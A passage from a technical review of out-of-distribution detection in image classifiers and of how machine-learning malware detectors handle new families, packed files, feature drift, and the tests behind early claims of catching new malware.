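The vector in the second row could come from a clearly written but ambiguous digit. Confidence ranks it far below the short vector in the third row, but energy ranks it above. If unfamiliar images mostly produce short vectors, as Pearce and colleagues found for clothing, energy distinguishes them from ambiguous digits better than confidence does. Energy still depends on the same class scores, so it misses any unfamiliar image that raises one of them as much as a digit would. Brightening an image without limit, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, can also raise its energy without limit.

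### Distance to the training data

Another kind of score asks how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's final layer. Let z be the input's final-layer vector, μ_c the average vector for training class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary around their class averages in each direction. The *Mahalanobis score* is the negative squared distance to the nearest class average:

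s(x) = −min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by its usual variation. A shift of 1 adds 100 to the squared distance in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.25 in a direction with a standard deviation of 2. The score can therefore flag an input with an unusual combination of features even if the classifier labels it confidently. Engineers need access to the network's internal layers and must run the training data through the network once to compute the averages and the covariance.

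Distances computed in the final layer cannot overcome the feature overlap that Pearce and colleagues measured. Comparing raw pixels avoids the network, but works only for simple images. Shafaei and colleagues tested a method that used distances to the nearest training images in pixel space. It matched or beat the other methods on small greyscale images, but its performance was close to chance on larger colour ones.

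### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a set of networks that engineers train separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. Their answers should agree on familiar inputs, where the training data constrained all of them, and may differ elsewhere. With M networks, one averages their class probabilities and scores the input by the negative entropy of the average:

p̄(x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(x), s(x) = Σᵢ p̄ᵢ(x) log p̄ᵢ(x)

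If one network assigns 99% probability to a 3 and another assigns 99% to an 8, their average gives each digit about 50%, so the score is low. The score is also low if both networks split their probability between 3 and 8, so some methods subtract the networks' average entropy from the entropy of the averaged prediction to isolate the disagreement.

The method multiplies the computation needed for training and for each prediction by M, and it flags an unfamiliar input only if the networks make different mistakes on it. Shafaei and colleagues point out that networks with the same design and training data may share their biases. They tested an ensemble of five networks and a substitute that needs only one trained network, which it runs seven times with randomly chosen parts switched off. Neither did as well as a simple classifier applied to the class scores of a single network. The substitute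 did better than the ensemble, possibly because the ensemble was trained partly on adversarial examples.

### Training on sample outliers

In *outlier exposure*, engineers collect some unfamiliar inputs x′ and train the network to give all K classes equal probability on them, while it learns the usual labels y for the familiar inputs x:

loss = −log p_y(x) − β · (1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ(x′)

The constant β weights the added term, which is smallest when each of the K classes has probability 1/K. At run time, the detector can use softmax confidence as before. The method requires retraining and, above all, a suitable sample of outliers.

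Shafaei and colleagues measured how much a detector's accuracy depends on the choice of outliers. Each of their tests uses three datasets. The first supplies familiar images, the second supplies outliers for tuning the detector, and the third supplies different outliers for testing it. They evaluated each method on 308 such triplets, using equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The most direct method, a neural network trained to separate the familiar images from the tuning outliers, was nearly perfect on held-back images from those two datasets, which are the only two a conventional test would use. When the outliers came from the third dataset, its average accuracy was 68%.

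Methods with fewer adjustable parts had less opportunity to overfit to the tuning outliers, but they didn't do well either. ODIN, which divides the class scores by a temperature and changes the image slightly before reading off the confidence, did best on larger images, with an average accuracy below 80%. The number of classes affected accuracy more than image size did. Most methods did much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, two collections of equally small colour photographs with 100 and 10 classes. Better image classifiers weren't better outlier detectors on average.

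These results are from 2018, and later methods improved on them. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) reimplemented 35 methods in one code base because earlier papers had used inconsistent tests, and some had reported only the datasets on which their method did well. They found that post-hoc scores were generally no worse than methods that require special training, and that extra outlier data seemed unnecessary or needed more study. Outlier exposure should still help an operator who knows which unfamiliar inputs to expect and has a sample of them, but a good result on those inputs is weak evidence of how well the method will detect other kinds.

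### Density models

All the scores above except pixel distance start from a classifier. A *density model* ignores the labels and estimates p(x), the probability density of the training distribution at each input. The detector uses s(x) = log p(x) as its score and rejects improbable inputs. Dupont suggested this remedy after his experiment with the chicken, and the idea goes back at least to the 1990s.

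Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested it on image collections. Most of their analysis concerns Glow, a model built from a reversible function f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. Training adjusts f until the lists follow a simple known distribution, such as a bell curve in every dimension. The density of an image is then

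log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Researchers usually convert the result to bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a *lower* figure means a *more* probable image.

| Training data | Images scored | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Clothing, training set | 2.902 |
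| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Clothing, test set | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST digits | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |

The clothing model gave digits a higher likelihood than its own training images. The gap between digits and test garments was 1.125 bits per pixel, or 882 bits over an image's 784 pixels, so a typical digit's density was about 2⁸⁸² times that of a typical garment. The whole distribution of digit scores had shifted towards high likelihood, so the gap wasn't due to a few odd images. A detector that rejected low-likelihood images would have rejected garments before digits.

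Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other kinds of density model and in Glow models trained on faces and on ImageNet. Averaging five independently trained models made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would not have helped. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers, so the effect isn't symmetric.

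#### Why simpler images can be more probable

Their main explanation is about variance, and a simple model, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, illustrates it. Up to a constant, the model's log density at x is −x²/2. Draws from this curve have an average log density of −0.5, because x² averages 1. Draws from a narrower curve, with the same mean but variance 0.25, average −0.125 under the same model. The narrower source therefore gets the higher likelihood, even though the model fits the wider one perfectly. Over 784 independent pixels, the difference adds up to 294 natural-log units. An image with every value exactly at the mean scores highest, although the model would almost never generate it.

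For real models, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the difference in average log-likelihood between an unfamiliar source q and the training source p. If both have the same mean x₀, the difference is about

½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p)]

The Σ terms are the covariance matrices of the two sources, and ∇² log p is the curvature of the log density. In a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, the curvature is negative, so a source with smaller variance gets a higher likelihood whatever the model's parameters. The SVHN house numbers had smaller variance than the CIFAR-10 photographs in all three colour channels (49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1). The paper concludes that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Making photographs greyer, which shrinks their variance, raised their likelihood as predicted, and images of a single constant colour had the highest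 likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

The derivation is weaker for digits and clothing. It assumes that the two datasets have equal means, which Nalisnick and colleagues checked for the colour photographs. But digits leave more of the image black than most garments do, so their means differ. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, and suggest that the models capture low-level statistics rather than what an image depicts.

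*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) disputes that the unfamiliar images lie inside the training data. It proves that a flat boundary separates MNIST from Fashion-MNIST, and attributes the high likelihoods to particular model designs and poor optimisation. It also reports that an ordinary multivariate bell curve competes well with the neural models. The boundary shows that no digit is a blend of garments, but it doesn't refute the argument about variance, which concerns average likelihoods. Finding such a boundary also requires examples from both collections, while a density model is trained on only one. The results with better-optimised models are a stronger objection, since they suggest that the failure isn't inevitable for this pair of datasets.

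#### Likelihood ratios

One obvious fix is to reject images with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with low ones. Shafaei and colleagues found that such a two-sided rule improved a related detector, which compresses each image and measures how well it can be reconstructed. The rule still fails when unfamiliar images have ordinary likelihoods.

*Likelihood ratios* try to remove the advantage of simple images by comparing two models:

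s(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

The background model p₀ should capture what makes an image probable regardless of its subject, such as large areas of plain black. If a digit scores well only because it is mostly black, both terms are high and cancel. In figures from Nalisnick and colleagues, digits need 1.833 bits per dimension under the clothing model but only 1.262 under a Glow model trained on digits, so comparing the two correctly assigns the digits to the digit model.

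That calculation uses a model of the outliers the detector is supposed to discover. Researchers can train the background model on distorted copies of the familiar images, but the result then depends on how they distort them. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) makes a related correction based on how complex each image is. Both approaches need more than a good density model, which was originally supposed to be enough by itself.

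### What learning theory rules out

Experiments can show that particular scores fail, but they can't show whether a better one exists. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, approached the question mathematically. An algorithm A receives n labelled examples S from the familiar source and none from the unfamiliar one. Its output must then both classify familiar inputs and flag unfamiliar ones, and its risk R_D is its expected loss on a mixture D of the two. OOD detection is *learnable* for a set of possible mixtures if some algorithm satisfies

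E over S of [R_D(A(S)) − min over h of R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

for every mixture in the set. In words, as the training set grows, the algorithm must approach the best available rule h, whichever unfamiliar source turns up.

Learning the best rule for flagging unfamiliar inputs is impossible without restrictions on the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When the two sources overlap, the same input could come from either. The best rule accepts such inputs if outliers are rare and rejects them if outliers are common, but the training data contain no information about how common outliers are.

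Forbidding overlap doesn't remove the problem. A finite training set leaves gaps, and an input that falls in a gap may be a familiar kind that the sample missed or something new. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable for a broad class of rules of limited complexity. For neural networks and for detectors based on softmax or energy, they show that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the positive result also assumes a large enough network and an unlimited supply of training data. The number of possible small greyscale images has nearly 1,900 digits, so the result offers no practical guarantee.

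In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to ROC AUC and prove impossibility results for ranking too. This matters because a detector could conceivably rank inputs well even if no threshold worked. They conclude that we should not expect a single algorithm to work everywhere.

The positive results depend on a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues show that if every unfamiliar input lies more than some distance τ from every possible familiar one, detection is learnable under suitable conditions, and a nearest-neighbour method can achieve it. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) ask what other conditions would be enough. They also weaken the definition of learnability, so that the algorithm may keep drawing familiar examples until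 it has enough, even if nobody knows beforehand how many it will need.

| Assumption about the two sources | Learnable in the weaker sense? | Can one fix the sample size in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap larger than τ | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs have a bounded spread |
| No overlap, and one source has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs have a bounded spread |
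| No overlap, and familiar inputs occupy a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, with a continuous density for familiar inputs | Yes | No |

When there is a gap between familiar inputs and outliers, Garov and Chaudhuri's method accepts an input if it lies within τ of some training example and flags it otherwise. No outlier can be that close, so the method never accepts one, and it flags fewer familiar inputs as the training examples fill in their region. They suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. However, an attacker has a reason to remove the gap by making a malicious input resemble harmless ones, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

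### Near and far inputs in current benchmarks

Benchmarks now usually divide unfamiliar inputs into *near-OOD* and *far-OOD*. In OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues defined near-OOD images as those with new classes but a similar style, and far-OOD images as those with new classes and an obviously different style. By this definition, Fashion-MNIST is near-OOD for MNIST because both show pale shapes on a black background, even though confidence scores separate the two datasets fairly well. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the current split for ImageNet is based on how hard the images are to detect as OOD. Detectors' lower scores on the near-OOD group are therefore partly a result of how the benchmark's designers sorted the images.

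Several easy tests no longer distinguish between methods. In 2022, Yang and colleagues found scores above 99% on some benchmarks. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) moved to larger problems and compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes of photographs.

The hardest recent test uses mistakes in ImageNet. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image using reverse image search and descriptions from a language model, and a third joined them for disputed cases. They kept 655 images that showed an identifiable object outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish originally labelled as an electric ray. They returned 962 to the known classes and excluded 980 as ambiguous.

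The paper tests combinations of eight image classifiers and 21 post-hoc scores. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the best combination, a very large network with a refined Mahalanobis score, accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones. Some form of Mahalanobis score was best for six of the eight classifiers. The best result for ResNet50, an older network, was 80.2%. The paper also tests models that match images with text, some of which compare an image with the names of objects outside the 1,000 familiar classes. Even with these models included, no combination accepted less than 51% of the unfamiliar images.

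This test is deliberately severe. The people who built ImageNet had mistakenly assigned every image to one of the classes, and 358 of the 655 show a close relative of the labelled class, such as a different breed. One of the strongest classifiers did 3.8 times better on NINCO, another hand-checked near-OOD collection, which implies that it accepted roughly a fifth of the images there. The training set may also contain the same mistakes as the validation set. If it includes other Denison barbs labelled as electric rays, those fish are statistically familiar, even though none of the 1,000 labels fits them.

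*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) shows how badly a result can be distorted when the class treated as "unfamiliar" was in the training data. Its detector got a ROC AUC of 0.326 on a document benchmark with this flaw, well below chance. After the researchers retrained without that class, the value was 0.911. They then tested 24 standard benchmark pairs for the same flaw. The test flagged only one, a pair they had expected to be intrinsically hard, so the flaw doesn't seem to explain poor near-OOD results in general.

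A method that works well on one kind of unfamiliar image may work poorly on another. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), a score called Residual was excellent on images unlike the known classes (far-OOD) but weak on unfamiliar plankton that resembled them (near-OOD). Another score, Energy, showed the reverse pattern. Most methods did better on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones, contrary to the usual expectation, so these labels don't reliably predict difficulty outside the collections they were created for.

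These scores usually need retuning when applied to another field. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that researchers developed and tuned most methods on natural photographs. To compare the methods fairly across fields, it searches for new settings on each benchmark, validating on sample outliers where the benchmark supplies them. A security team using one of these scores would also have to retune it, and Shafaei and colleagues found that settings that work on the available outliers may fail on new ones.

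## How a malware detector sees a file, and what a new family changes

The image classifiers in these experiments receive every pixel. Many malware detectors instead receive a fixed-length summary of each program, because programs range from a few kilobytes to hundreds of megabytes. Two programs with the same summary get the same classification, even if they behave differently when run. Whether a detector recognises a new malware family therefore depends on what its designers included in the summary as well as on its training files.

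### From a file to 2,568 numbers

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with headers, which tell Windows how to load the program and which functions it *imports*, or borrows from shared libraries. After the headers come sections with code, data and resources such as icons. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, published features from 1.1 million PE files, together with software that extracts the same features from other files. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, introduced version 3 of the format, which turns each file into 2,568 numbers. They illustrate it with a fictitious program:

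| Feature group | What it records | In the fictitious program |
|---|---|---|
| Byte histogram | How often each of the 256 byte values occurs | Value 0 occurs 67,647 times |
| Strings | Number and length of readable strings, and matches for 76 patterns | 43,473 strings, 31 matches for "crypt" |
| Headers and sections | Sizes, versions, addresses and entropy | 12 sections, with 115,200 bytes of code |
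| Imports | Names of libraries and functions | CloseHandle and CopyFileW, from KERNEL32.dll |
| Signature | Number, date and kind of certificates | Two certificates, self-signed |
| Parser warnings | 88 features for errors and warnings while reading the file | Invalid dynamic relocation table |

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable the bytes are, from 0 for a single repeated value to 8 bits per byte for random data. The fictitious program's code has an entropy of 6.3. The data attached after its last section has an entropy of almost exactly 8, which is typical of compressed or encrypted data. To find such regions, Anderson and Roth's software slides a window of 2,048 bytes along the file and uses a 16-by-16 table to count how often different byte values occur at different levels of entropy.

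Names need different treatment because there is no limit to how many can exist. A formula called a *hash function* assigns each name to one of a fixed number of positions in the list. Anderson and Roth used 1,024 positions for imported functions and 256 for libraries. A function first seen after training also gets a position, but it shares that position with older functions, so the model can't tell them apart there.

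The parser warnings are useful because malware often breaks the rules of its file format, especially if someone modified it after compiling it. But the feature vector leaves out a lot. For example, it records that a program imports a function, but not when the program calls it or with what data. For files in other formats, such as Android apps and PDFs, only the first 696 numbers in the vector can be nonzero.

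### From the numbers to a verdict

Joyce and colleagues trained their detectors with LightGBM, which builds *gradient-boosted decision trees*. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features, for example whether the file's entropy exceeds 7.2, and each path through the tests ends at a *leaf* with a number attached. Training adds one tree at a time and fits it to the errors that remain. For a file with features x, the detector adds up the values vₜ(x) of the leaves it reaches and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

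F(x) = Σₜ vₜ(x), score = 1 / (1 + exp(−F(x)))

Joyce and colleagues' models have 500 trees with 64 leaves each, and every leaf must contain at least 100 training files. A family with fewer than 100 training files therefore can't have a leaf to itself. Of the 6,787 families they identified, 3,124 have five files or fewer, so the models can learn about these families only through what they share with other files.

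The operator still has to choose a threshold. In Anderson and Roth's original experiment, which used a smaller model, a threshold of 0.871 (a sum F of about 1.91) flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless test files and caught about 93% of the malware. They call their dataset relatively easy because they counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus engines had flagged it.

### Beyond the last split

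Trees behave differently from ReLU networks outside the training range. *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (2022) explains that an ordinary tree returns the constant of the leaf the input reaches, however far the input is from the nearest training example. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) calls this extrapolation "flat".

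File size provides an example, because Joyce and colleagues excluded files over 100 MB from their dataset. Suppose that the last split on size is at 20 MB, that size contributes −0.6 to the sum for every larger file, and that the other features contribute 3.0. A ReLU network might agree with the tree at 20 MB but subtract a further 0.01 for each additional megabyte. With these invented numbers, the scores are:

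| File size | Score from the trees | Score from the ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 25 MB | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| 90 MB | 0.917 | 0.846 |
| 400 MB | 0.917 | 0.198 |
| 1,000 MB | 0.917 | 0.0006 |

At a threshold of 0.871, the trees flag all four files and the network flags only the smallest. An attacker who pads a malicious program with junk data can't lower the trees' score any further through the size feature after 20 MB, but could push the network's score as low as needed. The trees may still be wrong about large files, because their score of 0.917 for a 1,000 MB file is based entirely on much smaller ones, and a user can't tell this from the output.

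Trees also cannot split on a feature that never varied in training. If a position in the list was zero for every training file, a new program with a nonzero value there gets the same score as an otherwise identical program with a zero.

Most unfamiliar programs probably stay within the training range on every feature but combine ordinary values in unusual ways. A decision tree's leaves cover every combination, including those with no training example nearby. A leaf with 100 training files in one corner gives the same output for a file in the opposite corner.

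### A network that reads the bytes

Some detectors read a file's raw bytes instead of a list of chosen features. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) presented one called MalConv, which reads up to about two million bytes in order. It converts each byte to a learned vector, because treating bytes as plain numbers would imply that 65 and 66 have similar meanings. It then applies 128 filters to successive blocks of 500 bytes and keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file. This suits PE files, whose parts can appear in almost any order. A final set of layers turns the 128 responses into a verdict.

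Anderson and Roth trained MalConv on the same files they had extracted their features from. It caught 92.2% of the malware at a false positive rate below 0.1%, slightly less than their trees caught. Training MalConv took ten days on two graphics cards. The trees took three hours to train, after 20 hours of preparing the features on a laptop. Researchers have since tried deeper networks and Transformers, the design used in language models, according to *Bytes to Threats* (2026).

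A raw-byte network can respond to traits that the EMBER format omits, but only if they helped to lower the loss in training. It can also learn shortcuts. Raff and colleagues warn that models trained on harmless files from a clean Windows installation learn to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign". File size can't cause the runaway scores in the table above here, because there are finitely many possible 500-byte blocks, so each filter's response has a maximum. However, a longer file gives each filter more places to find a strong response.

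### What can be new about a family

A new family may share traits with known malware because its developers copied code or used the same tools. Its files then reach leaves where most of the training files were malicious, and the detector catches the family even though none of its members was in the training set. Joyce and colleagues suggest that their models handle new versions of existing families well but perform clearly worse on novel families.

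Sometimes the features omit whatever distinguishes the family. A malicious program might look like an ordinary file-synchronisation tool but send the victim's files to a criminal's server. The EMBER features can record that it imports networking functions and contains web addresses, but not who owns the server. If harmless synchronisation tools have the same feature values, retraining on a thousand labelled examples won't separate the malware from them. An engineer has to add a feature or use another method, such as running the program and watching where it sends data.

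A family may also combine familiar traits in a way the model learned to treat as harmless. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. Like backup software, it needs functions that list, read, write and encrypt files. If the training set contained many signed backup programs and little signed ransomware, new ransomware with a valid signature may reach leaves with negative values. Every feature is within its usual range, so checking features one at a time won't reveal the problem. Retraining can correct the error if some recorded feature still differs between the ransomware and the backup software.

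A single family can present more than one of these problems, and outsiders can't always tell which one caused a missed detection. The cause still matters for maintenance, because missing features require a redesign, while misleading combinations of features may require only new labels.

### New features or shifted old ones

In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much two kinds of drift contribute to a detector's decline. *Feature-space drift* is the arrival of new features, such as a new programming library, and *data-space drift* is a change in the distribution of existing features. Their main dataset has about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 harmless Android apps from 2015 to 2021. Each feature is a string, such as a function name or web address, with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 otherwise.

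They trained a small neural network on 20,000 selected features and compared three procedures:

| Procedure | Choice of features | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Once, from the first three months | Never |
| Fixed features | Once, from the first three months | Monthly, on the latest three months |
| Updated features | Again every month | Monthly, on the latest three months |

Chen and colleagues tested each model on the following month and reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. The baseline's F1 fell over the years. Both retrained models kept a high F1 and scored almost the same, with fixed features slightly ahead in later years. Chen and colleagues suggest that frequent updates may pick up features that are useful only briefly. The result held with a half or a quarter of the training data, with 10,000 or 50,000 features, and with two other kinds of classifier.

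In the meantime, the number of distinct strings in the apps had grown from about 100,000 in the first three months to 3.6 million. By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred in any recent app, yet these were enough for the retrained network. The newly selected features didn't duplicate the ones they replaced, since the correlation between the two groups was close to zero. The new features were informative, with average weights 13 times as large, but they didn't improve the overall result.

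An experiment with LightGBM on Windows files from 2017 and 2018 gave the same ranking. The baseline's F1 dropped by 17% at the start of 2018, partly because EMBER's creators had deliberately chosen harder malware for that year. The two retrained models again performed alike. This experiment is a weaker test of new features than the Android one because a hash function compresses millions of strings from the Windows files into a fixed-length vector, and Chen and colleagues think this may itself stabilise the features.

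So most of the overall decline seems to come from changes in features that the detector already records. But the fixed-feature model received correct labels for three months of apps before every test, so its success doesn't show that an unchanged detector can cope with new malware. Labels also affected the comparison. DroidEvolver, which updates itself with its own predictions instead of true labels, reached an F1 of only about 0.6 to 0.7, and adding new features helped it. Monthly averages are also a poor measure of performance on any one family. If a detector missed every member of a small family because its features omitted the relevant trait, F1 would hardly change.

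### Packed programs

A *packer* compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores it in memory when the program runs. Static features then describe the routine and the scrambled contents instead of the original code. Malware authors use packers to hide from scanners, and software companies use them to protect their products from copying. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) found packing in 75% of the malware that one security vendor had collected and in up to 50% of the harmless software.

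The researchers wanted to know what static features still reveal about packed files. They ran 50,724 Windows programs through each of nine real packers and discarded the attempts that failed. They then trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on about 56,500 features.

One malware classifier learned to detect packing because all the harmless files in its training set were unpacked and all the malicious ones were packed. It flagged 23.4% of packed harmless programs as malicious, but only 2.6% of unpacked harmless ones. In another experiment, the harmless training files came from four packers and the malicious ones from five others. The test set swapped the two groups of packers, and accuracy fell below 13% for every such division of the nine packers.

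When the packers were evenly represented in both classes, the model did much better than many experts expected. Even when every training file was packed, it flagged 12.2% of harmless files and missed 11.2% of malicious ones. Packers leave traces of the original program behind. UPX, for instance, keeps one imported function from each library, and most packers preserve the headers of a program's resources. These traces help separate the classes but may have nothing to do with malice. Bytes from the headers of CAB archives, a Microsoft format for compressed files, were among the most useful. CAB headers occurred in 6,717 harmless and 1,269 malicious programs of the original collection.

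Such traces may disappear when the packer changes. Aghakhani and colleagues left out one packer at a time and tested the model on files from that packer:

| Packer left out of training | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|
| Petite | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| MPRESS | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Themida | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| PELock | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| UPX | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| Obsidium | 17.4% | 3.3% |
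| tElock | 43.7% | 2.0% |
| PECompact | 47.5% | 2.1% |
| kkrunchy | 83.1% | 2.5% |

The model missed few malicious files in any row, but for three packers it flagged nearly half or more of the harmless ones. It had learned to recognise harmless programs partly by their version information, which kkrunchy removes. A model trained and tested on kkrunchy files alone flagged only 9.4% of harmless files, so those files contained usable information that the first model had not learned because its training did not require it.

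The pattern of errors reversed when the researchers trained the model on their own packed files and tested it on packed programs from the original collection, whose packers were often unknown. The model missed 41.8% of the malware and flagged 7.3% of the harmless programs. An unfamiliar packer can therefore cause false alarms or missed malware, and the average error rate across known packers doesn't predict which.

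Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, examined which features classifiers use on the same collection. They trained a neural network on six mixtures of packed and unpacked files, built small decision trees to imitate it, and inspected the most important features by hand. When the malware was packed and the harmless programs were not, the top feature in four of five runs was QQSV, a four-byte string that Microsoft's compiler often produces. It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless files and about 350 of the malicious ones. As they added packed harmless programs, the network came to rely mostly on bytes from digital certificates, and it still did so when every file was packed. A different classifier, XGBoost, showed much the same pattern.

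They estimate that over 85% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. That figure depends on how they sorted the features, and a certificate is at least some evidence of where a program came from. The experiment still shows that balancing a dataset to remove one shortcut may expose another.

A packer can also remove nearly all the evidence. Aghakhani and colleagues wrote one that encrypts the entire program and always attaches the same unpacking code. A classifier trained on its output still reached 72.7% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, because file size and entropy survived encryption and the harmless programs in the collection tended to be larger. When they removed these two features and reselected the rest, accuracy fell to 50%. More training data would not have helped, because the remaining features carried no information about the label.

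This extreme case doesn't mean that packing defeats static detectors in general. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) used real malware from a commercial feed and found no strong link between packing and misclassification. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) concludes that models can classify packed files if the packers are not too novel and the training set represents them properly, which is a reasonable way to reconcile the studies.

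### Where the clothing comparison holds

A malware detector can give a high score to a file unlike anything in its training data, just as a digit classifier can give a high score to a picture of a shirt. Unlike the shirt, which has no correct digit label, a new malicious program does have a correct label, "malicious", and the detector may output it based on relevant or irrelevant features.

New families are also rarely new in every respect. A new malware family usually runs on the same version of Windows as older ones, imports many of the same functions, and is built with familiar compilers and packers. It may also contain code from an earlier family. These similarities give a detector a real chance of generalising, which the digit network never had with clothing, because clothing images share little with digits beyond their format. The similarities also make the family harder to recognise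 as unfamiliar, because many of its features match the training data.

Having only two labels creates a measurement problem that the clothing test doesn't have. A detector that called every unfamiliar program malicious would catch all new malware but also flag all new harmless software. The model trained without kkrunchy came close to this, flagging 97.5% of the malicious files and 83.1% of the harmless ones. A high detection rate on new families is therefore evidence of generalisation only if the detector also labels equally new harmless programs as harmless.

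## Claims about catching new malware, and the tests behind them

Researchers have claimed since at least 2001 that learned detectors catch new malware, but they have not always meant the same thing by "new". A file may be new because the training set lacked that exact file, because it appeared after training ended, or because it belongs to a family nobody had seen before. A file that is new only in the first sense may be a near-copy of a training file, so a high detection rate on such files is weak evidence that a detector will catch later malware or unknown families.

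### Two early detectors

In *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* (2001), Schultz, Eskin and colleagues claimed that their detectors more than doubled the detection rate of a signature-based method on new malicious programs. They downloaded 3,265 malicious programs from public file servers and collected 1,001 clean ones, most of them from a fresh installation of Windows 98 with Microsoft Office. They used a commercial virus scanner to label the programs.

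They tested the detectors by *cross-validation*. They divided the programs into five equal groups, trained on four of them, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. A "new" program was therefore any program outside the four training groups, whenever it had been written. The main results were:

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
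| Signatures | 33.75% | 0% |
| Learned, from readable strings | 97.43% | 3.80% |
| Learned, from byte sequences | 97.76% | 6.01% |
| Learned, with a stricter threshold | 65.62% | 0.39% |

Schultz and colleagues suggested the last setting for a mail server, where false alarms are a serious problem. Its detection rate is just under twice that of the signatures.

The researchers built their own signature method for the comparison because the commercial scanner that had labelled the files already had signatures for all the malware. Their method stored byte sequences that occurred only in the malicious training programs, and they acknowledged that such methods were not designed to catch unknown malware. They also said they couldn't compare their detectors with the hand-written heuristics in antivirus products because the companies did not publish them. The "doubling" is therefore an improvement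 over the group's own signature method, not over a commercial product.

The signature method could recognise a test program only by byte sequences from a training program, so its result also shows that at least a third of the "new" malware shared distinctive bytes with known malware.

The string-based detector also labelled a program malicious if none of its strings had occurred in training. Schultz and colleagues added this rule so that malware authors could not escape detection by encrypting or changing every string. The rule also flags any harmless program whose strings are all new, much as the classifier trained without files packed with kkrunchy flagged most harmless files packed that way. Most of the clean programs in the test came from a single installation, so the test was unlikely to show how often the rule flags harmless programs.

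Kolter and Maloof (2004), in *Learning to detect malicious executables in the wild*, used a more balanced collection of 1,971 harmless and 1,651 malicious programs. They selected the most useful features from more than 255 million distinct short runs of consecutive bytes in the programs, and compared several learning methods. Boosted decision trees did best, with a ROC AUC of 0.996. They called the detector a "fielded application" and believed it was the only one for this task built with machine learning.

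Two years later, Kolter and Maloof (2006) tested the claim more directly in *Learning to detect and classify malicious executables in the wild*. They applied their detectors to 291 malicious programs discovered after they had assembled the original collection. The boosted trees caught 98% of them at a desired false positive rate of 5%. Kolter and Maloof concluded that the method could be the basis of an operational system for detecting "previously undiscovered" malicious programs.

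This is better evidence than cross-validation because the test malware was actually discovered later. But all 291 files were malicious, so the test could only measure the detection rate. The 5% is a target false positive rate, and these files can't show whether the detector would have stayed within it on later harmless software. The discovery dates also don't show how many of the files were variants of malware families in the original collection.

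### A company's test of its own detector

Saxe and Berlin (2015), in *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features*, made a stronger claim with much more data. They were testing a detector that their employer, the security company Invincea, had already built into its product. The harmless files came mainly from Invincea's customers, and the malicious ones from a commercial feed and the company's private database. After labelling, they had 350,016 malicious and 81,910 harmless files.

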